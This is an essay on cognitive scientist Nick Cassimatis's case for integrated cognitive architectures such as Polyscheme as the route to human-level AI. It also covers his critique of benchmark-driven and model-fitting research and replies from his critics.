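# Nick Cassimatis's case for cognitive architectures over narrow AI methods

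## Who is Nick Cassimatis, and what did he want AI research to aim at?

Nick Cassimatis is a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who argued that artificial intelligence research had drifted away from its original goal, a machine with the full range of human thought. Between about 2002 and 2013, he built a system he hoped would be a step toward that goal, brought together other researchers who still cared about it, and criticised academic science for rewarding work on smaller problems. He accepted statistical methods and used neural networks alongside logic in his own programs, but he denied that any single method would be enough, or that a series of better scores on separate tasks would add up to human intelligence.

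The cognitive scientist Mark Changizi, a friend and former colleague, says in an interview on MacSurfer that Cassimatis took up AI research at fifteen and wrote a French-to-English translation program, which helped him get onto *USA Today*'s list of the top twenty high school students. He then earned his undergraduate and doctoral degrees at MIT and a master's in child psychology at Stanford. The writer Razib Khan says in *Nick Cassimatis*, the notes to a March 2024 episode of the podcast *Razib Khan's Unsupervised Learning*, that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, supervised Cassimatis's doctorate.

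In his 2002 thesis, *Polyscheme*, Cassimatis described a system of the same name in which several kinds of knowledge and reasoning work together on a situation. Drawing on child psychology, he tested the system on scenes that researchers show to infants and young children to find out what they know about the physical world. He then became a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where he continued to work on Polyscheme at the Human-Level Intelligence Laboratory. He and two of his students also started SkyPhrase, a company whose software let people search Gmail and Twitter in ordinary English.

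Yahoo bought SkyPhrase in 2013, and Cassimatis went into industry. VentureBeat, in *Dry.io wants to democratize software development using AI*, reports that he stayed at Yahoo for a few years, headed the Intelligence Innovation Lab at Samsung Research America, and in April 2018 founded Dry.io, a four-person company he funded with money from the SkyPhrase sale. A Dry.io user wrote about a hundred lines describing an application, and the platform assembled the rest from ready-made components. Cassimatis told VentureBeat that the design drew on knowledge representation, a branch of AI in which researchers look for a small set of building blocks that can express everything people know. He called the result "a periodic table for software". His research had long reflected the same hope that a small core could support many uses.

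According to Khan, Cassimatis's start-up in 2024 was Dry.Ai, also a platform for building applications with little or no code. Khan introduces him as an "erstwhile artificial intelligence researcher". Cassimatis expected the excitement over large language models (neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT) to fade as earlier waves of enthusiasm had.

### What he meant by human-level AI

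Cassimatis's target was human-level intelligence, which he defined by behaviour in a 2006 symposium paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*. A system has it if it can handle the situations a person can handle, just as competently. A human-level conversationalist, for instance, can have the same kinds of conversations as a typical human. Under this definition, a silicon system that works nothing like a brain could qualify. The definition also allows for partial success, since a machine might reach the human level in conversation before it did in anything else.

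Narrow AI is a system or method for one task or one kind of task. Chess programs are the standard example, and Cassimatis used them too. They play only chess, while a person can learn a new game quickly and carry over some skill from the last one.

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, reasoning, attention and action, intended to support thinking in many domains. To give it a new task, the designer changes only its knowledge. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, treats a task as a search through possible steps toward a goal. ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, combines if-then rules with a model of human memory, and psychologists use it to predict how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make. Polyscheme is also a cognitive architecture.

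### The intelligence problem

The "intelligence problem" is Cassimatis's name for the question of how unintelligent parts, such as neurons or transistors, can combine to produce human-level intelligence. He distinguished it from two related projects: finding out how the human brain solves the problem, and building a computer with human-level intelligence.

Cassimatis thought the question mattered to philosophy as well as engineering. People have purposes and solve problems creatively, but physics describes atoms and molecules without mentioning either. Anyone who believes that people are entirely physical needs to explain how purposes and creative problem solving arise from atoms and molecules. He suggested that this might be the last major challenge for that view of the world.

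In 2006 Cassimatis saw no sign of an answer, as no model of the mind could fully understand language or solve problems that a young child finds simple. He picked three puzzles to illustrate what was missing. He did not claim they were original, and he warned that they might not be the most important ones.

Cassimatis illustrated the *qualification problem* with a map. A hill symbol means that there is a hill at that place, unless the mapmaker was lying, a developer levelled the hill after the map came out, or the map shows shifting sand dunes. These exceptions have exceptions too. The symbol may still be reliable for dunes if they are preserved as part of a historical site, or if the map uses constantly updated satellite images. People recognise each exception almost as soon as they meet it, though nobody could have taught them every one in advance, and a programmer could never finish listing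 them.

The *relevance problem* is to explain how the reader came to think of sand dunes at all. People know an enormous amount, yet they often find the relevant piece in less than a second. Ordinary conversation depends on this. Someone who hears that a friend left the bat in the garage needs to think of baseball, not flying mammals, before the next sentence arrives. Checking every known fact would take far too long, and nobody knew how to program a computer to choose which facts to check before looking at them.

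The *integration problem* arises because human reasoning is varied. One everyday judgement may require estimating probabilities, remembering a similar case and applying strict logic. AI had workable techniques for each, but they used very different computational methods. A probabilistic program calculates with numbers that represent degrees of likelihood, while a theorem prover derives one sentence from another. Both can easily run on the same computer, but it is much harder to let each influence the other partway through a line of reasoning. Cassimatis designed Polyscheme largely for that purpose.

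Cassimatis wanted a research community that would have to face these puzzles. A group could spend years making a chess program stronger, or a grammar tool more accurate, without encountering any of them.

### A symposium, a magazine and a proposed new field

This goal was unfashionable when Cassimatis went into AI in the early 2000s. He told Khan that many people tried to discourage him because the field had lost much of its allure. Many of those who remained had given up on human-level AI and turned to more tractable or more practical problems.

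To find others who shared his goal, Cassimatis chaired a three-day symposium in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2004 with Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. The symposium, "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research", was one of eight that AAAI, the main American association for AI research, held there that weekend. The programme in dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2004* suggests that the speakers agreed more on the goal than on how to reach it. Ben Goertzel and two colleagues presented an "integrative architecture" called Novamente. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski argued for "psychometric AI", which means building machines that can pass tests of mental ability. Bill Hibbard proposed integrating AI research within reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

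A special issue of AI Magazine with the same title followed in 2006 (*Vol. 27 No. 2*), the year of AI's fiftieth anniversary. Cassimatis and Winston wrote the introduction with Erik Mueller, a specialist in commonsense reasoning. The issue gave the cause a bigger audience, but it was produced by a small group. Five of the seven articles came from groups that had presented at the symposium, and four of those had the same titles as the symposium work, or nearly the same. The other two were an article on cognitive architectures by Pat Langley and one by Cassimatis himself.

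Seven years after Arlington, the circle was still active but had not won over the field. In 2011 Langley organised another AAAI symposium, whose stated objective was to "pursue the initial goals of artificial intelligence and cognitive science", according to EIS Blog's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011). The symposium opened with a discussion of why AI research had gone astray, so other senior people shared the complaint and still felt the need to make it.

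Cassimatis's most ambitious proposal, made in the 2006 paper, was to create a new subfield within cognitive science with its own scientific standards and funding. He called it "intelligence science", admitting in a footnote that he lacked a better name. He argued that proving a theorem, fitting a model to reaction times or measuring brain activity will always be easier for someone who does not also have to explain intelligence. As long as journals and funders reward those results on their own, a prudent researcher will leave the intelligence problem to somebody else. He wanted a field in which nobody could seriously propose a complete theory of cognition that ignored qualification, relevance and integration, just as nobody could seriously propose a complete theory of grammar that ignored verbs.

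The field never got the separate standing he asked for, and he left the university. He explained why in the interview with Changizi, when SkyPhrase was still independent. He said the best way to prove a theory of human-level language understanding is to build a system and show that it understands language. But academic communities preferred "smaller, incremental results that can be precisely quantified", and a scientist building one large, complicated system cannot publish as often as an academic career requires. He also said that funders would pay for near-term applications and for research with no application in sight, but for very little that might pay off in two to ten years. He called the pursuit of human-level AI "extraordinary science", closer to seeking immortality than to treating a disease, and compared the usual incremental approach to climbing mountains to reach the moon.

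This account is Cassimatis's own, and he gave it to a sympathetic friend while he had a company to promote. According to the same interview, traditional academic funding had supported Polyscheme for about a decade, so the system he found confining did pay for his main project. Business also brought pressures. Searching Gmail and Twitter is a narrow task by his definition, and he conceded that SkyPhrase was "still a long way from human-level language understanding".

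### The case against one overriding goal

Cassimatis's idea had been out of favor, but by the 2020s some of the richest companies in AI had declared a similar goal, under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that pursuing this goal has made the research worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that predate the AGI boom but that, in their view, it has made worse. People use the term "AGI" for different things and mistake that for agreement. Vague goals lead to vague experiments, whose claims nobody can refute. Definitions that look purely technical hide value judgments. Luck and money determine the goals, since researchers chase top scores on benchmarks, the standard task sets for comparing systems, to gain reputation and funding. The promise of generality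 lets builders put off deciding what a tool is for, and engineers cannot properly test a product that is supposed to work everywhere. Finally, a goal that depends on enormous computing power leaves most people, and most other disciplines, out of the decision. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to adopt many specific goals and let a much wider group choose them.

Cassimatis shared parts of this view. He too thought the profession rewarded better scores without asking what the scores were for. One of their examples of misplaced goals is the neglect of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI, which other researchers sidelined for decades for reasons that turned out to be poor. He made the same kind of complaint about the neglect of a different line of research. His 2006 paper is also pluralist in asking for only one subfield among several and calling human-level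 intelligence "just one" of the goals of cognitive science. But he disagrees with them at the end of the paper, where he looks forward to the progress that could come when large numbers of people and institutions "make this their overriding goal".

Cassimatis assumes that intelligence is a single problem that can be solved. If he is right, when a field splits its work into many specific goals, nobody works on the connections between them, which may be the hard part. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues assume that "intelligence" and "generality" have no settled meaning, and that whatever meaning people give them reflects their values. On their view, researchers who aim for AGI cannot tell whether they are getting closer to it.

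His definition is open to this objection. A surgeon, a farmer and a six-year-old face different situations, and "a typical human" does not specify whose situations count or who judges the competence. His puzzles are less vulnerable to it. The qualification problem is specific enough that a researcher can work on it, and clearly fail, without accepting anyone's account of general intelligence. He said little about the purpose of the research, describing the technological benefits of success as "obvious enough". His critics want that purpose debated openly. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose the support and benefit of human beings, though this is surely as open to dispute as intelligence is. They accept that, and hope democratic deliberation can resolve it.

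Neither side offers evidence that could settle the matter, such as a comparison of fields that had a unifying goal with fields that did not. Cassimatis reasoned from analogies and from what he had seen journals and funders reward. His critics gather other scholars' findings about hype and weak experiments, but much of what they describe comes from an industry with billions of dollars to spend, which a small subfield in 2006 would not have had. They also grant that a better account of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and they do not rule out unifying goals in principle. Much therefore depends on Cassimatis's assumption that people's many mental abilities share enough machinery for someone to build it once.

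## Why did he think human-level AI needs one integrated architecture?

Cassimatis defended that assumption in his own article for the 2006 special issue. He described how much a human-level machine appears to need and argued that the usual ways of supplying it would fail. He then proposed that a fairly small core of reasoning abilities could provide most of what such a machine needs. Polyscheme was his attempt to build that core.

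### The profusion problem

Human-level AI seems to require vast knowledge and many algorithms that are hard to combine. Cassimatis called this the profusion problem. To illustrate the knowledge part, he imagined a program that answers questions about football schedules. A user may ask when the Pittsburgh Steelers play their first game after the World Series, after the next full moon or after "my daughter's birthday". Even this seemingly narrow program therefore needs facts about baseball, the moon and the user's family, and its designer has no clear way to rule out the rest of human knowledge. Cassimatis thought existing large stores of everyday facts, such as Cyc, were useful, but none held everything that such questions might involve.

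His example of the procedural side was spoken dialogue. A computer that talks with people has to turn sound into words, work out the grammar, infer what the speaker wants and plan a reply. In 2006 engineers used a different class of algorithm for nearly every stage. They recognized speech with hidden Markov models, which estimate the most likely sequence of words behind a noisy signal. They worked out grammar with search programs, and the speaker's intentions with logic, probability or stored examples. People carry out these stages together, since what a listener knows about the speaker's plans can settle which word the listener heard. A machine with the same ability would need all these algorithms to influence one another as they ran, and human-level AI would need other abilities besides dialogue.

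### Why he rejected the usual remedies

Cassimatis considered whether a computer could learn the knowledge and algorithms for itself, and concluded that existing learning methods were not enough "by themselves". That conclusion leaves room for learning within a larger design. He objected that most learning methods belong to one formalism, meaning one way of representing and processing information. Training a neural network by adjusting its connections, for example, still produces a neural network, with the weaknesses of neural networks. Researchers could also train a system to choose among several existing methods, but that would not create new ones. Even if learning supplied all the pieces, somebody would still have to make them work together. He was judging the methods of 2006, long before large language models.

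Another remedy is to translate every problem into a single formalism, such as search or probability. Cassimatis granted that this had worked in many fields, but he thought a system built this way would always keep some of the limits of its underlying method.

Cassimatis thought that keeping each method in its own module and letting the modules pass messages combined the methods too loosely. A program that plans a robot's movements considers many possible moves, and he wanted a probability estimate, a remembered case or a logical deduction to affect which move it tries next. If the planner is a sealed module, the other modules can only supply its starting information or react to its finished plan.

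This is an argument by elimination. It gives reasonable grounds for thinking that each remedy had a drawback in 2006, but not that the drawback was permanent. Engineers can make modules exchange messages more often, for example, and Cassimatis gave no measure of how closely the methods must interact for a machine to reach human-level intelligence.

### The cognitive substrate hypothesis

His alternative started from how people deal with new subjects. Human brains evolved to their present state before airplanes or stock trading existed, yet people can think about both. They must be using older mechanisms, presumably ones first used for handling objects and living with other people, and some way of adapting them to new subjects.

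From this he drew the cognitive substrate hypothesis, which holds that once a machine solves a relatively small set of reasoning problems as well as people do, the rest of human-level AI becomes relatively easy. The machine that solves them is the "substrate". His first guess at the set was reasoning about time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causes, uncertainty, beliefs and desires. Researchers would build the substrate, find ways to restate problems from other domains as ones the substrate can solve, and eventually automate the restating. He added that the hypothesis would still be useful if it held for most domains but not all.

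The linguist Ray Jackendoff supplied some of the evidence. Jackendoff had found that a few concepts from physical motion can express meanings that have nothing to do with motion. In the examples Cassimatis borrowed, only the label on GO changes:

| Domain | Representation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Space | GO (John, to: room) | John entered the room |
| State | GO-state (John, to: drunk) | John became drunk |
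| Time | GO-time (class, to: 9pm) | Class extended to 9pm |
| Possession | GO-possession ($100, to: John) | John received $100 |

Psychology experiments also linked verbs to spatial arrangements. In one, people consistently matched the verb "push" with a picture of figures side by side, and "respect" with a picture of one figure above another, perhaps because respecting someone resembles looking up at them. In another, people found sentences with verbs like "respect" harder to understand while looking at a horizontal arrangement. Brain studies had found visual and motor regions active when people were not perceiving anything.

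One possible objection to Cassimatis's argument is that in the 1970s Roger Schank proposed a modest set of basic concepts for representing much of the meaning of language, and human-level AI did not follow. Cassimatis replied that Schank's concepts included causation, and nobody had built a program that reasoned about causes as well as a person does. Even if a set of concepts can express every problem, a program still needs a way to solve them.

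### From human minds to machines

The evolutionary argument is persuasive about people, since nobody has a brain region that evolved for equity markets. But it does not show that the old mechanisms are few. Evolution had a very long time to accumulate them, so people could have a large and untidy collection. The argument also relies on the "means of adapting them to new subjects", which may be where most of the difficulty lies. Cassimatis discussed automating this adaptation only briefly, and assumed for the time being that existing research on analogy would provide much of the solution.

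His reply to Schank also applies to Jackendoff's examples. Someone who gives John $100 no longer has it, but someone who tells him a rumour still knows it. The same GO can represent both, but a machine needs separate knowledge about money and rumours to draw the right conclusions. Similarly, a substrate that reasons well about time could work out which game follows a birthday, but somebody would still have to tell it when the birthday is. The hypothesis therefore helps more with the profusion of algorithms than of facts.

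The psychological experiments show that pictures and abstract words affect each other, but not that people rely mainly on spatial machinery when they think about respect.

Even if people have a small substrate, a machine might not need one. Cassimatis defined human-level AI by behaviour, so a system that behaved that way without a small substrate would count. Human reuse of old mechanisms is evidence that a compact design is possible, which was a good reason to look for one. The claim that AI *needs* integration depends on the profusion problem and on his rejection of the other remedies.

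### How Polyscheme works

Even a small substrate has an integration problem, because the best programs for reasoning about time work differently from the best programs for reasoning about beliefs. Cassimatis's solution, Polyscheme, consists of modules called specialists, each with its own data structures and methods. One may contain if-then rules, another a map, and another a neural network, and a fourth may read a camera. They communicate in a shared language of propositions, which are statements that can be true or false.

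All the specialists work on the same proposition at the same time. Cassimatis, in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Attention Manipulations on Operator Performance in C2 Task*, his final report on a US military research project, describes a loop that runs continuously:

1. A focus manager selects the next proposition, in the simplest version from a queue.
2. Each specialist reports whether it has the proposition as true, false or unknown.
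3. Each specialist receives all the reports and makes its own inferences from them.
4. Specialists can then add propositions to the queue, delete them or change their order.

No specialist goes on to step 3 until all of them have reported. This prevents one from building on an assumption that another already has evidence against.

Suppose a camera specialist detects that a floor is wet and that a child is running. A rule specialist has the rule that wet floors are slippery, and a neural network has learned to classify running on a slippery floor as dangerous. The system first focuses on "the floor is wet", and the rule specialist infers that the floor is slippery and queues that proposition. On the second turn, the system focuses on the queued proposition and the network stores it. On the third, the system focuses on "the child is running", and the network classifies the situation as dangerous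 and queues its conclusion. The other specialists receive that conclusion on the fourth turn. Cassimatis gives the same example with letters instead of a floor and a child, and concedes that the process is "relatively cumbersome" for what looks like a two-step inference.

He accepted the extra work because of two principles. The *common function principle* is that many AI algorithms, however different they look, consist of the same few basic operations in different orders. The *multiple implementation principle* is that many different methods can carry out each operation. In 2006 he listed four operations, which he called common functions, and showed how a neural network that recognises objects could perform them all:

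| Common function | What it does | How the neural network does it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward inference | Works out what follows from known facts | Takes an object's features as input and produces its category |
| Subgoaling | Finds what it would help to know next | Asks for the features it needs as input |
| Identity matching | Finds other objects that might be the same one | Returns objects it has put in the same category before |
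| Simulating alternate worlds | Works out what would follow if things were different | Takes imaginary features as input |

Search uses two of these functions. If a robot does not know whether a door is locked, it simulates a world in which the door is locked and infers what follows, then does the same for a world in which it is unlocked. If something else is uncertain in either world, the robot repeats the procedure for that.

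*Stochastic simulation*, a way of estimating probabilities by running many imagined cases, uses the same two functions in a different order. If the door is probably locked, the robot simulates the locked world more often. It estimates the probability of any other statement, such as "the robot will arrive late", as the share of simulated worlds in which the statement is true. A neural network could perform every inference in this procedure, and the order of the steps would still make it a simulation.

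Once two algorithms are written as sequences of the same kind of step, a designer can merge them. Cassimatis imagined an eleven-step task that needs both if-then rules and a Bayesian network, which calculates how the probability of one fact depends on others. Matching and applying the rules takes steps 1, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and updating the network takes steps 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 11. Because steps 3, 6 and 7 belong to both, the rules can use the result of step 2 at step 3, long before the network update is finished. In a conventional modular system, the rules could usually use only the network's final result.

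A more practical combination pairs search with memory. One kind of search starts from a random guess and changes one true-or-false value at a time. If a memory specialist finds a similar past situation, it can suggest changing several values at once, and the search then corrects whatever does not fit.

The design depends heavily on the focus manager, which has to choose the next proposition from everything the system could consider. This is very close to the relevance problem, one of the puzzles Cassimatis wanted a theory of intelligence to solve. His simple version used a queue and requests from the specialists to make the choice, but he expected to need something more sophisticated for his long-term aims. Human designers also had to decide how the specialists would interact.

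### Robots that track objects and take another's view

Cassimatis and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory used Polyscheme to control a mobile robot that followed another robot. The other robot went behind an obstacle, and an identical-looking robot came out on the other side. Polyscheme inferred that it was the same robot and steered toward it. On the way, the camera showed a barrier behind the obstacle that no robot could have passed, so Polyscheme concluded that it had seen two different robots.

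This was a good test of integration because the system had to combine vision with physical constraints and a library of typical paths, and then revise its conclusion while moving. When the researchers tried to state the physical rules for a general-purpose logical solver, the problem used up a desktop computer's memory on a grid of only about five cells in each direction. But the robot performed only one task, in a setting its designers had prepared it for, and Cassimatis gives no success rate.

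In another project, Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues studied how astronauts working together see a situation from each other's position, and used Polyscheme to give a robot a similar ability (*Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots*, 2005). If an astronaut says "Pass me the wrench" and there are several wrenches, the robot should choose one that the astronaut can see. Both Polyscheme and a model built in a version of ACT-R could handle this, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), so the wrench scenario is weak evidence for Polyscheme's particular kind of integration.

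In *A Task Domain for Combining and Evaluating Robotics and Cognitive Modeling Techniques*, Cassimatis, Trafton and colleagues point out that people who build integrated systems usually simplify the task to make it manageable, which makes the systems hard to evaluate properly. They suggest hide and seek as a better test.

### A parser made from physical reasoning

If the substrate hypothesis is right, mechanisms built for one domain should work in a very different one. Cassimatis tested this by turning a model of infants' physical reasoning into a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence. He describes the physical model, the S6 system from his thesis, as viewing a simple world in two dimensions, keeping track of which object is which, and inferring unseen events.

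The conversion depends on treating speech as a series of events. Saying a word is an event, and saying a phrase is a larger event with words as its parts. Word order is order in time. In "John saw the man with the telescope", the words "with the telescope" must belong to something else in the sentence, and the listener has to decide what. Cassimatis compares this to finding an object on the floor below its shelf. Something must have pushed it. If there are claw marks on the shelf, the unseen push may be the same event as a cat's walk along it. For the parser, likewise, the telescope question is whether two events are identical. (The parser's candidates were "John" and "the man", though a linguist would normally choose between "saw" and "the man".)

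In *Grammatical Processing Using the Mechanisms of Physical Inference* (2004), Cassimatis works through the sentence "The dog John bought bit him". The word "bought" needs an object, but none follows it. The parser infers an unspoken object and identifies it with "the dog", much as S6 infers that something is behind a screen. Cassimatis added grammatical knowledge to the existing specialists without having to change how they represented information.

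He also tried to explain a grammatical rule this way. In "The doctor Mary met at Bill's house likes herself", the word "herself" has to refer to the doctor. Someone tracking a moving object can usually ignore its parts, because they move with the whole, so Polyscheme focuses less on anything it has identified as a part. "Mary" and "Bill's house" are parts of the longer phrase that begins with "the doctor", so the parser is less likely to connect "herself" to them. The explanation is ingenious, but it seems to fail for "The doctor admired Mary's picture of herself", where "herself" normally refers to Mary even though "Mary" is part of a longer phrase.

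The parser shows that physical concepts can represent a surprising amount of grammar. Cassimatis presented how little extra work it took as a sign that the substrate would speed up AI in other domains too. But he had to find the parallels between physical concepts and grammar himself, and any new domain would require similar work. He tried the parser on chosen examples and didn't report its accuracy on a test corpus (a large collection of sentences with known structures), so it can't be compared with other parsers of the time. He wrote that "considerable work remains".

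Murugesan and Cassimatis did some of that work two years later in *A Model of Syntactic Parsing Based on Domain-General Cognitive Mechanisms* (2006). They acknowledged that nobody had shown the earlier parallels to be enough for a sophisticated grammar, and they restated the main rules of an established one, Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar, as relations between events. They argued that a noun such as "dog" needs "the" before it, just as opening a locked door requires taking out the keys first. Their program accepted "the dog" and rejected "the go", because "go" needs a noun before it.

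This paper too has no accuracy figures. It opens by observing that people who hear "I saw a star with a telescope" picture someone looking through the telescope, but that "I saw an astronomer with a telescope" usually suggests that the astronomer has it. Choosing between these readings requires knowledge of astronomers as well as grammar, which is why Cassimatis wanted integration. Murugesan and Cassimatis left this for future work.

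### Later results with numbers

The best measurements of Polyscheme come from planning and spatial reasoning, where Cassimatis compared it with satisfiability (SAT) solvers, general programs that look for true-or-false values that meet a set of constraints. The first task was to find the shortest path across a grid whose obstacles moved over time. A standard solver needs a separate variable for each object at each moment, such as "door 17 is open at time 1" and "door 17 is open at time 2", so the problem grows quickly as the period gets longer. The Polyscheme program combined search with a rule matcher and could reason that the robot moved at some unspecified time, working out when only if it mattered.

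Its running time stayed about the same as the period grew. Averaged over ten runs, it was faster than a solver called LazySAT on problems with more than about 5 time points, and faster than MiniMaxSAT, a stronger competitor, on problems with more than 35. On shorter problems, the extra work of coordinating specialists outweighed the benefit.

The second task was to place objects on a grid according to constraints such as "A is within ten units of B". Polyscheme combined search with a diagram that tracked the region where each object could be. Suppose A and B are over 70 units apart and C is within 10 units of B. The diagram immediately rules out A being near C, while a standard solver might have to check millions of arrangements. Cassimatis generated the problems at random to avoid choosing ones that suited his system. MiniMaxSAT did better on small grids, but Polyscheme did clearly better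 on large ones.

These results support his claim that a combination of methods can outperform a single general method. They support Polyscheme's shared focus less strongly, because he did not compare Polyscheme with a system that used the same methods in ordinary modules. He also acknowledged that the gains were specific to problems involving space and time, and that further research was needed to learn whether they would extend to other problems. Under the substrate hypothesis they should, because space and time are foundations for thinking about almost everything else.

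In *An architectural framework for complex cognition* (2011), Kurup, Bignoli, Cassimatis and colleagues tried Polyscheme on spatial constraints, language understanding and planning. They found advantages even on small problems, including better scaling and more compact representations. But they described the individual tasks as "fairly straightforward" and said traditional symbolic methods could have solved them.

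## Why did he distrust benchmarks, and how would he measure progress?

AI researchers usually show progress by solving a well-defined problem faster than an existing system, as Cassimatis tried to do when he timed Polyscheme against MiniMaxSAT. He didn't object to such results, but he complained that a field can collect them for decades, and succeed by its own standards, without getting closer to human-level intelligence.

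### Success by a field's own standards

In his 2006 paper, Cassimatis described two kinds of result that the AI field rewards. One is a proof that an algorithm meets an ideal standard, for example that a theorem prover derives everything that follows from its premises and nothing else, or that a method for updating a Bayesian network converges on the correct probabilities. Cassimatis saw the practical value of such proofs, and wanted the software in nuclear power plants to be correct "as much as anyone". But nobody expects the researcher to show that human-level intelligence involves solving the problem the algorithm solves. People's reasoning often falls short of these standards, and he suggested that some of their errors may be a consequence of being able to handle so many kinds of problem.

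The other kind of result is a better score. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and a planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A more accurate tagger or a faster planner can advance a career whether or not it brings human-level AI closer. A tagger that labels "bat" as a noun is scored as correct even if it can't tell whether the speaker means the animal or the baseball equipment. Choosing between those meanings is the relevance problem, which the score doesn't measure.

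Cassimatis found the same pattern in the neighbouring sciences. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky try to predict which sentences people accept as grammatical. At times their theories generated enormous numbers of possible structures and then ruled out the bad ones. No listener could plausibly sort through so many in a second or two, but this did not trouble the linguists because they regarded how the mind processes sentences as a separate subject. Neuroscientists earn credit for showing which brain regions are active during some kind of thinking, even if they don't explain how those regions do it. Psychologists judge a theory by its accuracy rather than by how much intelligence it explains. A surprising discovery about memory for places, which people share with other mammals, will usually impress them more than another routine experiment on reasoning.

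These examples support the fairly modest claim that these standards give researchers no incentive to work on the intelligence problem. They don't rule out progress on it as a by-product of pursuing better scores.

### The model fit imperative

Cassimatis devoted most of his criticism to cognitive modelling, although he considered it indispensable. Cognitive modellers choose a task, such as solving algebra equations, and write a program that imitates human thinking, taking about as long as people do and making similar mistakes. If the same program, with only a few adjustable settings, also predicts how people behave in other tasks, that is good evidence that its mechanisms resemble the mind's. Cassimatis called the drive to do this work the "model fit imperative".

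He chose his examples from research he admired. Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth had modeled some of the memory processes involved in understanding sentences. Cassimatis thought that even with a dozen more models as good as theirs, he would still have little idea how people choose among interpretations or fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid. John Anderson had linked the mechanisms of ACT-R to brain activity during algebra. According to Cassimatis, Anderson himself said these models covered only cases where the steps are set in advance, not cases where people have to find a solution themselves.

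He also thought the imperative could slow research down. Suppose a team builds a program that can discuss someone's schedule as well as a human assistant, and asks sensible questions when it is unsure. The team must have found out how to combine sound, grammar, meaning and social knowledge within milliseconds, and how to pick the right facts out of millions. A reviewer could still reject the work because the program's reaction times don't match people's. To satisfy the reviewer, the team might spend years running experiments on dozens of components, with no assurance that they were the ones that mattered.

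Davies and Francis make a similar complaint with a fable in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Research Methods in Cognitive Science*. In "Car World", scholars build ever faster cars and compare them statistically. A student proposes a vehicle that flies, and her committee asks whether it will be faster than existing cars or have better traction. It won't, so they can't see what she would contribute. Davies and Francis add that modellers who run their own experiments have less time to build the model, while those who borrow data can study only what somebody else recorded. They argue that when a program does something new, the fact that it works is an acceptable evaluation, even without statistics.

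That standard has its own risks. A president of the AAAI complained in *We Need Better Standards for AI Research* about the "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a paper reports that a computer has done something new without making clear what others can learn from it. Davies and Francis's partial answer is to remove parts of a system one at a time and see which ones it depends on.

Cassimatis still wanted intelligent programs to explain data, but he wanted researchers to start with the fact that people are intelligent at all. Many kinds of program can solve algebra equations, so reaction times help show which kind is most like the brain. In 2006 no program had human-level intelligence, so there were no candidates to compare. By the same reasoning, reaction times and error rates become important again once there are several candidates.

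### Birds and the Wright brothers

Cassimatis illustrated the argument by imagining a science of birds. Its researchers could predict when birds mate, or how fast their wings flap at a given speed and body weight, without discovering how a bird stays in the air. He then imagined the Wright brothers submitting their aeroplane to these researchers. The plane wouldn't help them predict anything about birds, and its wings didn't flap. To win approval, the brothers might have spent decades studying flapping before they returned to the main problem of how to fly. Their plane showed that the principles they had found were enough for flight.

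The analogy is a good argument against treating a close fit as an explanation. A formula for flapping rates could be perfectly accurate and still leave out lift. The analogy also shows why building something is a useful test, because a plane based on a theory that omits something essential won't fly.

The Wrights' plane only partly explains how birds fly. It gets its lift from fixed wings, which helps to explain how a bird glides, but its thrust comes from a propeller. Birds get their thrust by flapping, so researchers still have to study flapping to explain how a bird keeps itself moving. In the same way, a machine could be intelligent and leave much of human intelligence unexplained. Cassimatis partly accepted this. He wrote that to understand how the brain produces intelligence, researchers need a program as intelligent as a person and some evidence that its mechanisms, or at least its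 behaviour, reflect what happens in people.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues make this point more strongly in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but deny that building a human-like system would by itself explain human cognition. Their objection is strongest against a system that learns to imitate people by a process its builders can't follow. It applies less to Polyscheme, because Cassimatis could say what each specialist contributed, but he would still have needed separate evidence that human minds work the same way.

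The history also doesn't fit the analogy neatly. Wilbur Wright had watched buzzards twist their wing tips to recover their balance, and the brothers controlled their plane by twisting its wings. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small model wings, the kind of patient work on components that Cassimatis thought cognitive science overvalued. But they measured things they had reason to think mattered for flight, so their example still supports his advice to choose the right data.

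Anyone on the beach at Kitty Hawk could see whether the Wright brothers' plane was in the air. There is no such obvious test for intelligence, and researchers need a way to tell good work from bad long before they have a finished machine.

### Besold's defence of ordinary science

Cassimatis repeated the 2006 argument in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Modeling Have the Same Problem* (2012). The same year, he published a bolder paper, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Must Be an Extraordinary Science*. The cognitive scientist Tarek Besold replied to it in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Must Be a Science* (2013). According to Besold, Cassimatis claimed that normal scientific standards are often incidental to the pursuit of human-level AI and sometimes hinder it.

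Cassimatis cited SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing and moving blocks in a simulated world, as a landmark that had appeared without the experiments or proofs that research reports now have to include. Besold replied that Winograd's dissertation did compare SHRDLU with other programs and gave some rudimentary performance figures. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had also based their General Problem Solver on a systematic analysis of people's reports of their own thinking. These examples show that early AI was more scientific than Cassimatis suggested, but they don't show that the programs were important because of the measurements.

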